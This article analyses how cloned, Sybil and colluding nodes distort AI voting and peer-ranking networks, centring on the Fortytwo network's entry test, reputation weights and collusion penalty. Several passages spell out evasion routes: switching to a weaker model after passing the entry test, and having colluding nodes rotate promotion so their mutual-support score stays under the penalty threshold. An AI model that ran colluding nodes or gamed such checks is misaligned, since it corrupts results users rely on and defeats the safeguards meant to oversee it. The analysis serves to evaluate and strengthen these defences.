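# Duplicated and Colluding Models in AI Voting and Peer-Ranking Systems

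## How models vote on answers and why copies distort the result

AI voting and peer-ranking systems put the same question to several models and combine the results into one answer. The models are usually large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can answer the same question differently each time they run. The idea is that a panel will make fewer mistakes than a single model because separate models seldom make the same mistake. Developers increasingly use fixed panels to check facts, review code and grade the output of other models, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). Others have built open networks, where anyone can connect a model and earn rewards for taking part.

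An account in such a network is a node, and the person or organisation behind it is its operator. The tally counts nodes, but a user would like to count separate pieces of evidence. The two numbers differ when one operator runs several nodes, several nodes run the same model, or different models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Voting and ranking

In majority voting, each model gives an answer and the system returns the one that more than half of them gave. Where a question has many possible answers, as in arithmetic, the system may settle for the most common one. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, tried a stricter rule: at least k of n models had to agree, and otherwise the ensemble gave no answer. With 50 instances of Meta's Llama3-70B-instruct on multiplication problems, stricter thresholds lifted the share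 of correct answers among those given from 0.61 to 0.88. The ensemble got no more questions right than a single instance did, though. It withheld an answer more often where it would have been wrong. (When the prompt allowed the model to work step by step, voting did raise accuracy.)

In the other design, models rank answers. An evaluator, a model that judges the output of others, scores each answer or picks the better of two. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker models write the answers and a different group of models scores each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, including factual contradiction. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) presents the Fortytwo network, in which every node both writes and ranks answers.

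Pairwise judgements need a further step before they become a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item *i* a positive quality score $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

If answer A has a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1, A should win three comparisons in four. Only the ratio matters, so scores of 6 and 2 give the same result. In practice, the scores are usually calculated from the wins. If evaluators compare A and B 40 times and A wins 30, the best-fitting scores are in a ratio of 3 to 1. If one operator then adds 20 comparisons, all won by B, each answer has 30 wins and the fitted scores are equal. Neither the win counts nor the scores show that a third of the verdicts came from one source.

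### Four causes of the same tally

Suppose four nodes out of nine back the same wrong answer. They may be Sybil nodes, which look separate but belong to one operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the AI version of this attack, in which one agent poses as many to create a false consensus or inflate a reputation. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) point out in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* that majority voting is the classic target, because an attacker who can create accounts freely can outnumber the honest voters.

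They may also be harmless clones, like the 50 Llama instances above, which were openly copies of one model. Clones can even be useful when they receive different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a vote among three classifiers of speakers in council meetings, all built on one model but with different inputs. The majority was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone.

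A third explanation is collusion, in which operators who really are different people coordinate their votes or scores to favour the group. The dishonest evaluators that Jo simulates give full marks to their partners' answers and zero to everyone else's. Honest models from different developers can also make the same mistake without any copying. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), this happened often enough that a whole panel did not meaningfully beat its best single judge.

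Each case needs a different remedy. Identity checks could expose Sybil nodes but not colluders, who are who they claim to be. Fines might deter colluders, but fining honest models would not remove a blind spot they share. Clones on an openly declared panel need a smaller weight but no policing. Some attacks fit more than one category. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by Cui and Du in which an attacker controlled a minority of agents that used confident reasoning, in a debate before the decision, to pull the others towards the attacker's answer. Honest nodes then cast votes that reflect one operator's opinion.

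The effect of copies also depends on whether they are voters or candidates (the answers or models being judged). Copied voters add weight to one opinion. Copied candidates give their owner more chances to have an entry come out on top by luck, even if no single verdict is biased. Cloned entrants on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, raise this problem. When every node both answers and ranks, as in Fortytwo, one operator's Sybil nodes can distort the result in both ways.

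### Condorcet's theorem and seven voters

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. In the modern statement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, every voter is right with the same probability *p*, which exceeds one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters *n* and approaches certainty. It equals

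$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right.

If seven independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least four are right, and so form a correct majority, is 87.4% (22.7% for exactly four, 31.8% for five, 24.7% for six and 8.2% for seven). If an operator adds two Sybil nodes that always vote wrong, a majority takes five of the nine votes, and all five correct votes must come from the original seven voters. Four correct votes are no longer enough, so the chance of a correct majority drops to 64.7%.

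| Nodes added | Correct votes needed | Majority right if the added nodes always vote wrong | Majority right if the added nodes copy one honest voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 5 of 9 | 64.7% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 6 of 11 | 32.9% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 7 of 13 | 8.2% | 70.0% |

Two Sybil nodes are enough to make the panel less accurate than any single honest member, and eight would make a correct majority impossible. An attacker must know which answer is wrong to do this every time, but one who pushes a fixed answer for profit does the same damage whenever that answer is false.

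The last column applies the same arithmetic to harmless clones that always vote with one of the seven voters. The loss is smaller and limited. Once the copied voter and its clones form a majority, the other six votes can't change the result, and the panel performs as well as that one voter.

Independence can fail without any copies. Voters who never communicate may still vote alike because they saw the same evidence or learnt to think in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such factors common causes. If one voter errs, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to have erred too. For LLMs, similar training is an obvious candidate for a common cause. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If the average correlation between voters stays at some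 positive value $\rho$, the variance of the share of correct votes approaches $p(1-p)\rho$ instead of zero as more voters join, where $p$ is each voter's probability of being correct.

Repeated answers from the same model to a single question are plausibly independent, but the theorem also requires the model to be right more often than wrong, and on some questions it isn't. For ensembles of identical models, Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues define a question's deceptiveness, which in their formulas amounts to the probability that the model gives its most likely wrong answer, given that it gives either that answer or the correct one. Under the most permissive threshold, adding enough copies makes the ensemble almost certain to be right when deceptiveness is below one half, meaning the model already favors the correct answer, and almost certain to be wrong when it is above one half.

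### Why a network cannot simply count operators

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that a network generally cannot limit each operator to one node unless a central authority vouches for operators' identities. Such a limit would reduce Sybil nodes to a minor problem.

Douceur's model separates entities, which are the participants, from identities, which are the names they appear under. Someone who receives only messages sees only identities. To check whether two identities belong to different entities, a participant can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of identities it has already accepted. Douceur examined the last two methods in the absence of a trusted agency.

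A test can show that nodes are separate only if it requires something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. Such a test measures resources, so an operator with ten times the hardware of the weakest node the network admits can pass as ten nodes. The network also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise an operator can pass, free the machine and pass again under a new name, repeatedly. Storage is a partial exception, because the network can keep requiring proof that a node still holds the data, although this ties up the node's disk. An AI network uses this general kind of test when it makes newcomers answer test questions before they may vote.

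Vouching can't reliably keep out fake identities either. If a network admits anyone for whom *q* accepted identities vouch, *q* dishonest entities can bring in as many fakes as they want. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough computing power to obtain *q* identities through the direct tests. When honest nodes run their tests at different times, even one weak machine can gain extra identities. With 100 honest nodes and a rule of ten vouchers, it can present a different name to each group of ten and end up with ten accepted identities.

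Duplicate identities reduce a system's safety margin. If a system tolerates a faulty fraction $\varphi$ of identities and each faulty entity can hold *g* identities, the system tolerates only a faulty fraction $\varphi/g$ of entities. For example, a system that tolerates faults in one third of identities tolerates only one faulty entity in thirty if each faulty entity can hold ten identities.

Douceur showed that a system without an authority can rule out Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly equal resources and all test one another simultaneously. If the system accepts identities that others vouch for, more participants must vouch for each identity than there are failures in the system. He thought these conditions unrealistic at scale. Designers who tie each node to an internet address are relying on an authority, perhaps without realizing it, namely the organizations that assign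 those addresses. Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that many admission checks slow people down or require an invitation, which makes them a poor fit for an open network.

### Agreement among honest nodes and the truth of the answer

Designers of open AI networks also draw on the older theory of Byzantine fault tolerance. Larin and colleagues cite its classical result, that a protocol can cope with faulty nodes as long as they number fewer than a third of the total. The result comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around an enemy city. They must agree on a plan by messenger, but some are traitors who may tell different people different things. Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals in total.

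Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will agree on a loyal commander's order if one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, so he must obey the order he received directly, in case the commander is loyal. Lieutenant 2 must do the same. If the commander is the traitor, one lieutenant attacks and the other retreats. The same limit applies to 3*m* generals with *m* traitors. If a method worked for them, three generals could use it to withstand one traitor by each simulating *m* generals.

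Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit because a lieutenant can then prove what the commander wrote. Jo's DecentLLMs, in which nodes sign their messages and the network delivers them within a known time, requires an honest majority of the workers and of the evaluators.

With or without signatures, the protocol guarantees that the honest nodes agree, but not that their answer is correct. Lamport and colleagues wanted all loyal generals to adopt the same plan, and they also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one. They did not formalize the second goal because that would require defining a bad plan. They suggested a majority vote, which a few traitors can tip only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan counts as bad. This reasoning works for a choice of tactics but not for a question with a right answer, where the honest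 voters may split four to three in favor of the correct answer and a few traitors could make the wrong one win. And if the honest nodes all make the same mistake, the protocol will lead them all to adopt it.

A poor answer can win even when no node is malicious. Jo describes protocols in which one node proposes an answer and the rest vote on it. In his example, seven nodes hold answers of different quality. Node 4 happens to be the proposer, and its answer wins with the votes of nodes 4 to 7, although better answers exist.

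The one-third limit is also a share of nodes, so an operator who can add Sybil nodes can exceed it. The seven-voter panel fails well before that point. With two Sybil nodes among nine, which is fewer than a third, a Byzantine protocol would ensure that every honest node recorded the same result, but that result would be wrong 35.3% of the time.

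## How the Fortytwo network ranks answers and weights its nodes

Nodes in the Fortytwo network compare answers in pairs, and nodes with a good record count more toward the result. Fortytwo, the lab that develops the network, reports that this method performs much better than majority voting, even with the same models.

An early version, described in *Self-Supervised Inference of Agents in Trustless Environments* (Larin, Nikitin and Firsov, 2024), had agents score answers instead of comparing them in pairs. Each agent submitted an encrypted answer and released the key only after a deadline, so that nobody could copy a highly rated agent. A pseudo-random rule then picked about a third of the other agents to score each answer, and the answer with the best weighted total won. An agent's weight depended on its rating, which was 1 minus the standard deviation of the gaps between its scores and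 each answer's average score. This gave the most influence to agents that scored like everyone else. The developers simulated ten agents of known ranking ability and found that ten rounds were enough to estimate that ability roughly.

The protocol of October 2025 replaced the scores with pairwise comparisons. Larin and colleagues argue that picking the better of two answers is easier for a judge than scoring answers consistently on a fixed scale, and they cite a 1927 theory of human judgement by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Their experiments don't test this claim directly, because none compares pairwise verdicts with absolute scores.

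### One query from start to finish

A query first goes to a group of nodes, or swarm, whose specialities match its subject. Each node writes an answer, and encryption can hide the answers until all are in. If *N* nodes answer, each then judges up to 3*N* random pairs of answers, none of which may include its own. The choice of pairs depends on the current state of a blockchain and on the node's identifier, so a node can't predict its pairs, but others can later check that it judged the pairs it was assigned.

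With 35 nodes, each would judge up to 105 of the 561 pairs available to it. Together, they would produce 3,675 verdicts on 595 different pairs, or about six per pair. The paper's formula gives each pair a 0.2% chance of going unjudged, so a typical query would miss about one pair. This does little harm, since both answers in a missed pair are still compared with many others.

For each pair, the node writes a reason of 50 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average in the experiments was 127. In a chemistry example from the paper, the judge lists what each answer lacks. It faults the first for identifying a compound as potassium iodide when the evidence pointed to a fluoride, and prefers the second.

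The verdicts then enter a weighted version of the Bradley–Terry model. The network looks for the quality scores $\pi$ that maximize

$$\ell(\pi) = \sum_{a} R_a \sum_{(i,j)\in V_a} \log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

Here $R_a$ is the reputation weight of node *a* and $V_a$ is the list of its verdicts. Each verdict (*i*, *j*) means the node preferred answer *i* to answer *j*, and the fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability of that outcome. The answer with the highest score wins.

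Suppose five nodes each compare answers A and B once. Two nodes with a weight of 0.9 choose A, and three nodes with a weight of 0.5 choose B. An unweighted count favours B by three to two. In the weighted fit, A has a total weight of 1.8 and B has 1.5, so A wins.

A verdict with a weight of 2 has the same effect as two identical verdicts with a weight of 1. Three clones that reach the same verdicts and have a weight of 0.8 each therefore influence the result as much as one node with a weight of 2.4. To deal with this, Fortytwo relies on an entry test and a penalty for nodes that regularly favour each other.

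### How a node earns its weight

Reputation has two parts, one for judging and one for answering:

$$R_i = \alpha R_{\text{ranking},i} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{generation},i}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Both parts are moving averages, which change a little after every round:

$$R_{\text{ranking},i}^{(t+1)} = \beta R_{\text{ranking},i}^{(t)} + (1-\beta)\, s_i^{(t)}$$

$$R_{\text{generation},i}^{(t+1)} = \beta R_{\text{generation},i}^{(t)} + (1-\beta)\, w_i^{(t)}$$

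In round *t*, $s_i$ is the share of the node's verdicts that agree with the final ranking, and $w_i$ is 1 if its answer won and 0 otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight past rounds keep. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and a node with a ranking score of 0.80 agrees with the final ranking on 63 of 105 pairs, its score drops to 0.78.

The two parts differ greatly in size. Among 35 equally good nodes, each wins about one round in 35, so its answering score settles near 0.03. A node that judges at random still agrees with the final ranking about half the time, so its ranking score is near 0.5. If the two parts count equally, a node that judges perfectly has only about twice the weight of one that judges at random and answers equally well.

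The paper describes the judging measure as Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, but its formula calculates the share of agreements. With Kendall's tau, the coin-tosser would score about zero and lose most of its influence. The paper also has a rule that raises or lowers reputation by a fixed step, caps it, and lets it decay when a node is inactive. Larin and colleagues don't explain how this rule fits with the moving averages, and they give no values for $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

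Neither the ranking nor the weighting measures whether an answer is correct. A node gains weight when it agrees with a ranking that the nodes produced together. If most of the swarm shares a mistake and the mistaken answer wins, the nodes that preferred it gain reputation and the ones that correctly objected lose some. Because reputation depends on agreement with the consensus, a node has a reason to predict what the others will prefer, which is a different task from finding the best answer. The developers see this dependence as removing any reason to vote strategically.

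### Three models behind 36 nodes

The main experiment used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Peer ranking scored 85.90%, compared with 68.69% for majority voting with the same models. The difference is about 34 questions, far more than chance would explain.

Larin and colleagues call the test configuration a 35-node swarm, but the nodes they list add up to 36:

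| Model | Nodes |
|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 17 |
| Qwen3 235B, in its reasoning version | 7 |
| Total | 36 |

These nodes run only three distinct models. Nodes running the same model can differ only in temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer. The developers used temperatures of 0.0 and 0.7 for each model but don't say how many nodes had which. At 0.0, a model should give the same answer, or nearly the same, each time it is given the same question.

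This makes majority voting a weak baseline here. If every copy of a model gave the same answer, the 36 votes would amount to three votes of unequal weight. Any two models that agreed would outvote the third, and GPT-OSS would win with 17 votes whenever all three disagreed. Answers from the nodes at 0.7 vary more than this, but extra copies of a model still add much less than different models would.

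Suppose 20 nodes choose option B because of the same faulty argument, and 16 choose option C because of a sound one. Majority voting returns B. Peer ranking instead treats each of the 20 answers as a separate candidate that has to win its own comparisons. A judging node that compares the two arguments side by side may detect the flaw, even if it made the same mistake in its own answer.

In one of the paper's examples, John stands in an otherwise empty bathroom, looking closely at a bald man in the mirror, when a light bulb falls on the man's head. The question is whether John should text him an apology. The majority said yes, but the top-ranked answer was that the bald man is John. The developers picked this example themselves from a benchmark of trick questions.

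The gain on GPQA Diamond therefore shows that when the majority was wrong, the candidates often included a correct answer, and the models could often recognize it. The paper doesn't report how often at least one candidate was correct, so it is unclear how much more the ranking could have improved.

It is also unclear whether the swarm beat its own best member. The paper's table of GPQA Diamond scores compares the swarm with five outside models, including GPT-5 Thinking and Grok 4, but omits the individual scores of its members GLM 4.5, GPT-OSS and Qwen3. The missing comparison matters because *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a panel can fail to improve meaningfully on its best judge.

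The result doesn't depend on who operates the nodes, so a single company with access to three models could run the same procedure on its own servers and expect the same gain. The developers chose all the models and settings for the test, so no node was run by someone with a private reason to favour a partner. The experiment can't show that independently operated nodes supply separate evidence, or that the ranking would stay this accurate if some operators wanted a particular answer to win.

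The ban on judging one's own answer is also less effective when nodes run the same model. Each of the 17 GPT-OSS nodes may judge the answers of the other 16, some of which could be almost identical to its own. If the model tends to prefer its own style of reasoning, the ban does little to stop that preference from affecting the rankings.

### Which parts of the procedure matter

The developers ran an ablation study, removing or changing one component at a time and rerunning GPQA Diamond to see what each contributes.

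| Configuration | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.9% | |
| Equal weight for every node's rankings | 83.2% | −1.7 |
| One model does all the ranking | 82.4% | −2.5 |
| No written reasons | 79.6% | −5.3 |
| One temperature for all nodes | 75.8% | −9.1 |

The full system scores 84.9% here and 85.90% in the main result, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also lists the last change as −10.1, which would be right only if the starting point were 85.9%.

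Reputation weighting is the smallest contributor. It adds 1.7 points, or three to four questions out of 198, and the table gives no margin of error. Without it, the swarm still beats majority voting by 14.5 points. The small effect is unsurprising because every node in the test ran a capable model and none tried to cheat, so the weights had few bad judges to suppress. They might matter much more in an open network, but this experiment doesn't show whether they would.

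With a single model as the judge, accuracy was 82.4%, so most of the improvement over majority voting remained. Using a mix of judges added 2.5 points, but the larger effect seems to come from having a model read and compare the answers.

Running every node at the same temperature caused the biggest loss, which Larin and colleagues take as evidence that the swarm needs varied candidates. They don't say which temperature they kept. If it was 0.0, the swarm would have had little more than three different answers to choose from. With a single temperature, the swarm still scored 75.8%, better than the majority vote. Requiring written reasons added 5.3 points, which suggests that the models judge better when they have to name the faults of each answer first.

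### Swarm size and cost

When the developers also varied the number of nodes, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose sharply between 3 and 7 nodes and levelled off near 30. Peer ranking was more accurate than majority voting at every size. They conclude that moderate-sized swarms provide most of the benefit, but leave open what would happen with a more diverse mix of models.

A plateau is expected with so few models. The first few nodes can add new models, but later ones can only resample a model already present. Resampling sometimes produces a correct answer that earlier attempts missed, but it can't help on a question that all three models reliably get wrong. The judges may also have reached their limit, in which case more candidates would not help either. Both explanations fit the curve, so 30 nodes is not a general figure for how many independent participants a network needs.

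Running the swarm costs about 40 times as much as asking one model. The paper counts 35 units for the answers and 5.05 for the ranking, assuming a comparison uses 5% as many output tokens as an answer. At that rate, 5.05 units cover about 101 comparisons in total, or roughly three per node. The published rule allows 105 per node, which would cost about 184 units across the swarm.

The discrepancy arises because the cost estimate uses a different way of choosing pairs. Larin and colleagues mention a more efficient method, in which the work grows only linearly, but they don't describe it. They also don't say which method produced the accuracy results, so an outside team could not be sure of repeating the same experiment.

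### Comparisons with other models

The developers also report scores of 84.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 99.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The swarm solved every problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 96.66% of those from 2025.

Fortytwo's announcement of these results, *Swarm Inference* (2025), claims more than the data support. It lists GPQA Diamond among the tests on which the swarm outperformed Grok 4 and four other leading models of the time, but in the paper Grok 4 scored higher than the swarm, at 87.70%. The announcement also attributes the results to a network of small models, although the test swarm ran models that, according to the paper, need enterprise-grade hardware.

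Another experiment added irrelevant text to the questions, such as a remark about a hungry cat on a roof, and relabelled the answer options with out-of-order letters. The swarm's accuracy fell from 85.90% to 85.78%. The paper reports an average fall of 6.20 points for the five outside models, although the scores in its table give 5.6. The abstract presents this result as resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. The published example contains a distraction but no hostile instruction, so it is weak evidence about such attacks.

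### The live network in 2026

The network's rules had changed by 2026. Under the April 2026 version of Fortytwo's guide for AI agents, a node that has answered a query may not judge the answers to it. The judges rank all the answers from best to worst and mark which ones are good enough. A Bradley–Terry model still combines the rankings.

Participants now also stake points. At the lowest level, a node stakes about 70 points to answer and about 18 to judge. A node loses its answering stake if fewer than half of the judges mark its answer as good enough. A judge loses its stake if its ranking is too far from the consensus, and the judges who were close enough share the forfeited points. Only the good answers count when measuring this distance, so judges can disagree about the bad ones without penalty. A judge who is right about the best answer when most others are wrong can now lose points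 as well as reputation.

The guide advertises the network with the benchmark scores from the 2025 paper. Those scores come from a fixed swarm of three large models in which every node both answered and judged. They don't show how accurate the live network is under the new rules and with whatever models its operators choose. An operator can host a model or, as Fortytwo's documentation explains, connect a node to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models hosted elsewhere. Two independent operators may therefore send their queries to the same model.

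In March 2026, Fortytwo's website gave inconsistent figures for the size of the network, with 1,048 active nodes and agents in one place and 210 connected nodes in another. It also showed between 5,700 and 5,900 completed queries a day. The number of operators or distinct models cannot be inferred from either node count. Fortytwo's documentation that spring described the network as a "devnet", a first phase of development that runs on a test version of the Monad blockchain.

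All the accuracy results described here come from the developers. In July 2026, Fortytwo's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed only the 2024 and 2025 papers, and neither measures accuracy among nodes run by separate operators. The rule that keeps answerers from judging applies to nodes rather than to operators, so an operator with two nodes could answer with one and judge with the other.

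## Whether Fortytwo's defences stop one operator running many nodes

Larin and colleagues want to prevent an attack in which one operator creates *k* nodes that use little compute to produce answers, either with a small model or from random noise. These Sybil nodes rank each other's answers high and the honest nodes' answers low. If the attack works, a poor answer wins, the operator collects the reward, and the Sybil nodes gain reputation while the honest nodes lose it.

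The developers propose four defences. Newcomers must pass a test before they can earn anything. The network lowers the weight of nodes that favour each other too often, sends nodes with a very low reputation back to the test, and gives less weight to rounds with unusual attendance. Larin and colleagues conclude that a Sybil attack can't make a profit under these rules. They support this with formulas, which outsiders can check, and a simulation, for which they report only the outcome.

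### What the entry test proves

The developers call the entry test proof of capability. A node chooses the fields it wants to work in and answers test questions on them. It passes if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[q_i \text{ answered correctly}]\; C(q_i) \ge \tau$$

Here $C(q_i)$ is the compute needed to answer question $q_i$ correctly and $\tau$ is the pass mark, so hard questions count for more. If the pass mark is 100, a node can pass with 20 correct answers that take 5 units of compute each or 50 that take 2.

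The network varies the questions so operators can't memorize the answers. It changes the numbers, rewords the text or joins several problems into one. It also reuses free user requests that were difficult for its existing nodes. Entry is easier in fields where the network lacks nodes and harder in crowded ones.

Larin and colleagues contrast this test with proof of work, in which computers solve otherwise useless puzzles, and proof of stake, in which participants lock up money. They argue that capability is harder to multiply than raw computing power, which people can easily outsource or pool, because a good node needs both hardware and careful setup.

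But operators can also outsource capability by connecting a node to a hosted model through OpenRouter. Fortytwo's documentation says registration requires an extremely powerful model and tells operators to pick one near the top of a public ranking. Once the node passes, the operator may switch to any other model. If the node is tested again, the documentation recommends switching back to a powerful model until it passes. The test therefore shows that the operator had access to a strong model that day, but gives little evidence about the model that will do the work.

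The test is even weaker evidence of who owns a node. If one operator registers 20 nodes with the same rented model, all 20 can pass without cheating. Under Douceur's condition, a test can show that nodes are separate only if they all take it at the same time. Fortytwo's nodes can register one after another, so a single OpenRouter account can serve all 20.

Fortytwo openly allows one person to run an unlimited number of nodes that use their own model, as long as each node has its own device and its own wallet (a blockchain account). According to the documentation, nobody can connect a wallet to its owner's identity unless the owner reveals the link. The device rule is looser for Fortytwo's container software, which can run several nodes on a machine with several graphics processors. Fortytwo also explains how one AI agent can control additional nodes in the newer app.

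During the development phase, people could apply for a single-use activation code, which let Fortytwo screen them. But an operator could also start a node without a code by holding 2 MON, the currency of the Monad blockchain, and 100 FOR, Fortytwo's token.

### How the network looks for mutual support

Since the entry test can't identify owners, the network has to infer collusion from behaviour. For each pair of nodes, it calculates

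$$c_{ij} = \frac{\text{rounds in which } i \text{ ranked } j \text{ in the top half}}{\text{rounds in which both took part}}$$

If nodes ranked each other at random, the developers would expect a score of about $N/(2(N-1))$ among $N$ participants. They typically set the threshold for suspicion, $\tau_c$, at 1.2 times this value. Above the threshold, the weight falls exponentially:

$$w_{ij}^{\text{adjusted}} = w_j \exp\left(-\lambda \max(0,\, c_{ij}-\tau_c)\right)$$

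Here $w_j$ is node *j*'s normal weight and $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient, typically 10 to 20. With 35 nodes, the expected score is 35/68, or about 0.515, and the threshold is about 0.618. If a node's partner always places it in the top half, the score exceeds the threshold by 0.382. With $\lambda = 10$, the node keeps $e^{-3.82}$, or about 2%, of its weight.

| Score $c_{ij}$ | Weight kept at $\lambda = 10$ | Weight kept at $\lambda = 20$ |
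|---|---|---|
| 0.515 (chance) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 44% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 16% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 5.9% | 0.35% |
| 1.00 | 2.2% | 0.05% |

This is a strong defence against the crudest version of the attack. If ten Sybil nodes always put each other in the top half, they end up with less than a quarter of one ordinary node's weight between them. (This counts the penalty once per node. Larin and colleagues don't explain how to combine the penalties from several partners.)

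An attacker can avoid the penalty, though, by having its Sybil nodes take turns. In each round, they all promote one node in the group and rank the others no better than chance. With five nodes, each is promoted in a fifth of the rounds, so any pair's score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.515, or 0.612. That is just below the threshold, so the network applies no penalty even though the nodes collude in every round. Four biased judges out of 35 could tip only a close contest, but adding nodes makes the penalty easier to avoid. With ten, nine judges favour the chosen answer and the score drops to 0.563.

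The score also covers only half of the stated attack, because a Sybil node that always ranks the best honest answer last doesn't raise its $c_{ij}$ with any other node. The network would have to detect that node through its judging record, which depends on its agreement with the final ranking.

Fortytwo punishes a bad record by slashing, which means taking away something a participant has put at risk. When a node's reputation falls below a set level, the network cuts it to zero, and the node must retake the full test, which the network marks against known answers. An operator who has spent months building a reputation has much to lose from misconduct, but the loss is smaller for a disposable node. Fortytwo also offers a "reset challenge" to any node that wants a fresh reputation, and the operator can always register a new wallet.

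The remaining defence gives each round a weight according to its attendance:

$$w_{\text{round}} = \exp\left(-\gamma \left|\log \frac{n}{\bar{n}}\right|\right)$$

where *n* is the number of nodes present, $\bar{n}$ is the historical average, and $\gamma$ is typically 1 to 2. If 35 nodes usually take part and ten Sybil nodes join them, the round counts for 78% of its normal value at $\gamma = 1$ and 60% at $\gamma = 2$. The honest nodes in that round lose the same percentage. This would slow down an operator who brings in many nodes for one round, but nodes that attend regularly become part of the average, and the discount fades.

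### Telling collusion from honest praise

The expected score of 0.515 assumes that nodes rank each other at random, but the network is meant to have them rank by quality. If one node runs a much better model than the rest, honest judges should put it in the top half nearly every time. At a score of 0.90, the penalty would treat that node as a colluder and remove 94% of its weight, even though it deserves the most influence.

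It is also unclear which node should be penalized. In the penalty formula, the weight of *j* falls when *i* praises it, so an attacker could weaken a good competitor by praising it in every round. In the developers' revenue formula, the same score reduces the income of *i*, the node that gave the praise. The direction makes no difference for two nodes that always praise each other, but among honest nodes the penalty formula punishes the best answerer, while the revenue formula punishes judges who recognize good answers.

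A better score would compare *i*'s opinion of *j* with everyone else's. If *i* puts *j* in the top half in 90% of rounds and the other judges do so in 88%, *i* is probably responding to quality. If *i* does so in every round and the other judges in only 20%, quality is a poor explanation. This comparison would still fail if most judges were Sybil nodes, because their opinion would then be the average. Larin and colleagues don't propose this comparison, and their evaluation doesn't measure how often $c_{ij}$ flags honest nodes.

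Honest nodes running the same model are harder to separate from Sybil nodes. If the 17 GPT-OSS nodes in the developers' test swarm favoured their own model's style, each could fill 16 of the 17 places in its top half with answers from the other 16. Their scores would then approach 1 even if their operators had not colluded. Giving near-copies less weight makes sense, but this penalty would leave all 17 with a combined weight of 0.37 of one ordinary node running another model.

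The same problem could easily arise on the live network. Fortytwo's app comes with a default model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and a default instruction, so operators who change neither run clones even if they don't know each other. The rankings alone might not distinguish five such operators from one operator with five nodes.

### What an attack costs and earns

To show that attacks don't pay, Larin and colleagues compare an attacker's income with the costs. An operator with *k* nodes earns, over *T* rounds,

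$$\text{Revenue}(k) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{\text{round}}^{(t)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{R_i^{(t)} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-\lambda c_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} R_m^{(t)}}\; \text{Reward}^{(t)}$$

Each node receives a share of the reward equal to its reputation divided by the total reputation of all nodes. The product then reduces this share once for every other Sybil node. Against this income, the developers set three costs:

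$$\text{Cost}_{\text{entry}} = k\, C_{\text{test}}\, n_{\text{tests}}$$

$$\text{Cost}_{\text{operation}} = k\, C_{\text{inference}}\, n_{\text{rounds}}$$

$$\text{Cost}_{\text{slashing}} = k\, R_{\text{initial}}\, \alpha_{\text{slash}}\, f_{\text{detected}}$$

The operator pays to answer the test questions and then to run the model in every round. The last line is the expected loss from penalties, where $R_{\text{initial}}$ is the starting reputation, $\alpha_{\text{slash}}$ is the share the network takes and $f_{\text{detected}}$ is the fraction of rounds in which it detects the collusion. The attack is profitable if revenue exceeds the sum of these costs. In the developers' simulations, it is never profitable when $\lambda$ is above 10 and the operator has more than one node, provided the test period is long enough to make entry far more expensive than operation.

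However, the revenue formula omits the threshold. Under the penalty formula, two nodes lose nothing if they support each other no more than chance would predict. Under the revenue formula, each of those nodes keeps only $e^{-5.15}$, or 0.6%, of its income. The table shows what an operator with two nodes would earn compared with the owner of one ordinary node, assuming $\lambda = 10$ and equal reputations. It ignores the slight dilution from adding a node to the swarm.

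| How often the two nodes put each other in the top half | Income under the published revenue formula | Income with the threshold restored |
|---|---|---|
| 51.5% of rounds (chance) | 1.2% | 200% |
| 61.7% of rounds (just below the threshold) | 0.4% | 200% |
| Every round | 0.01% | 4.4% |

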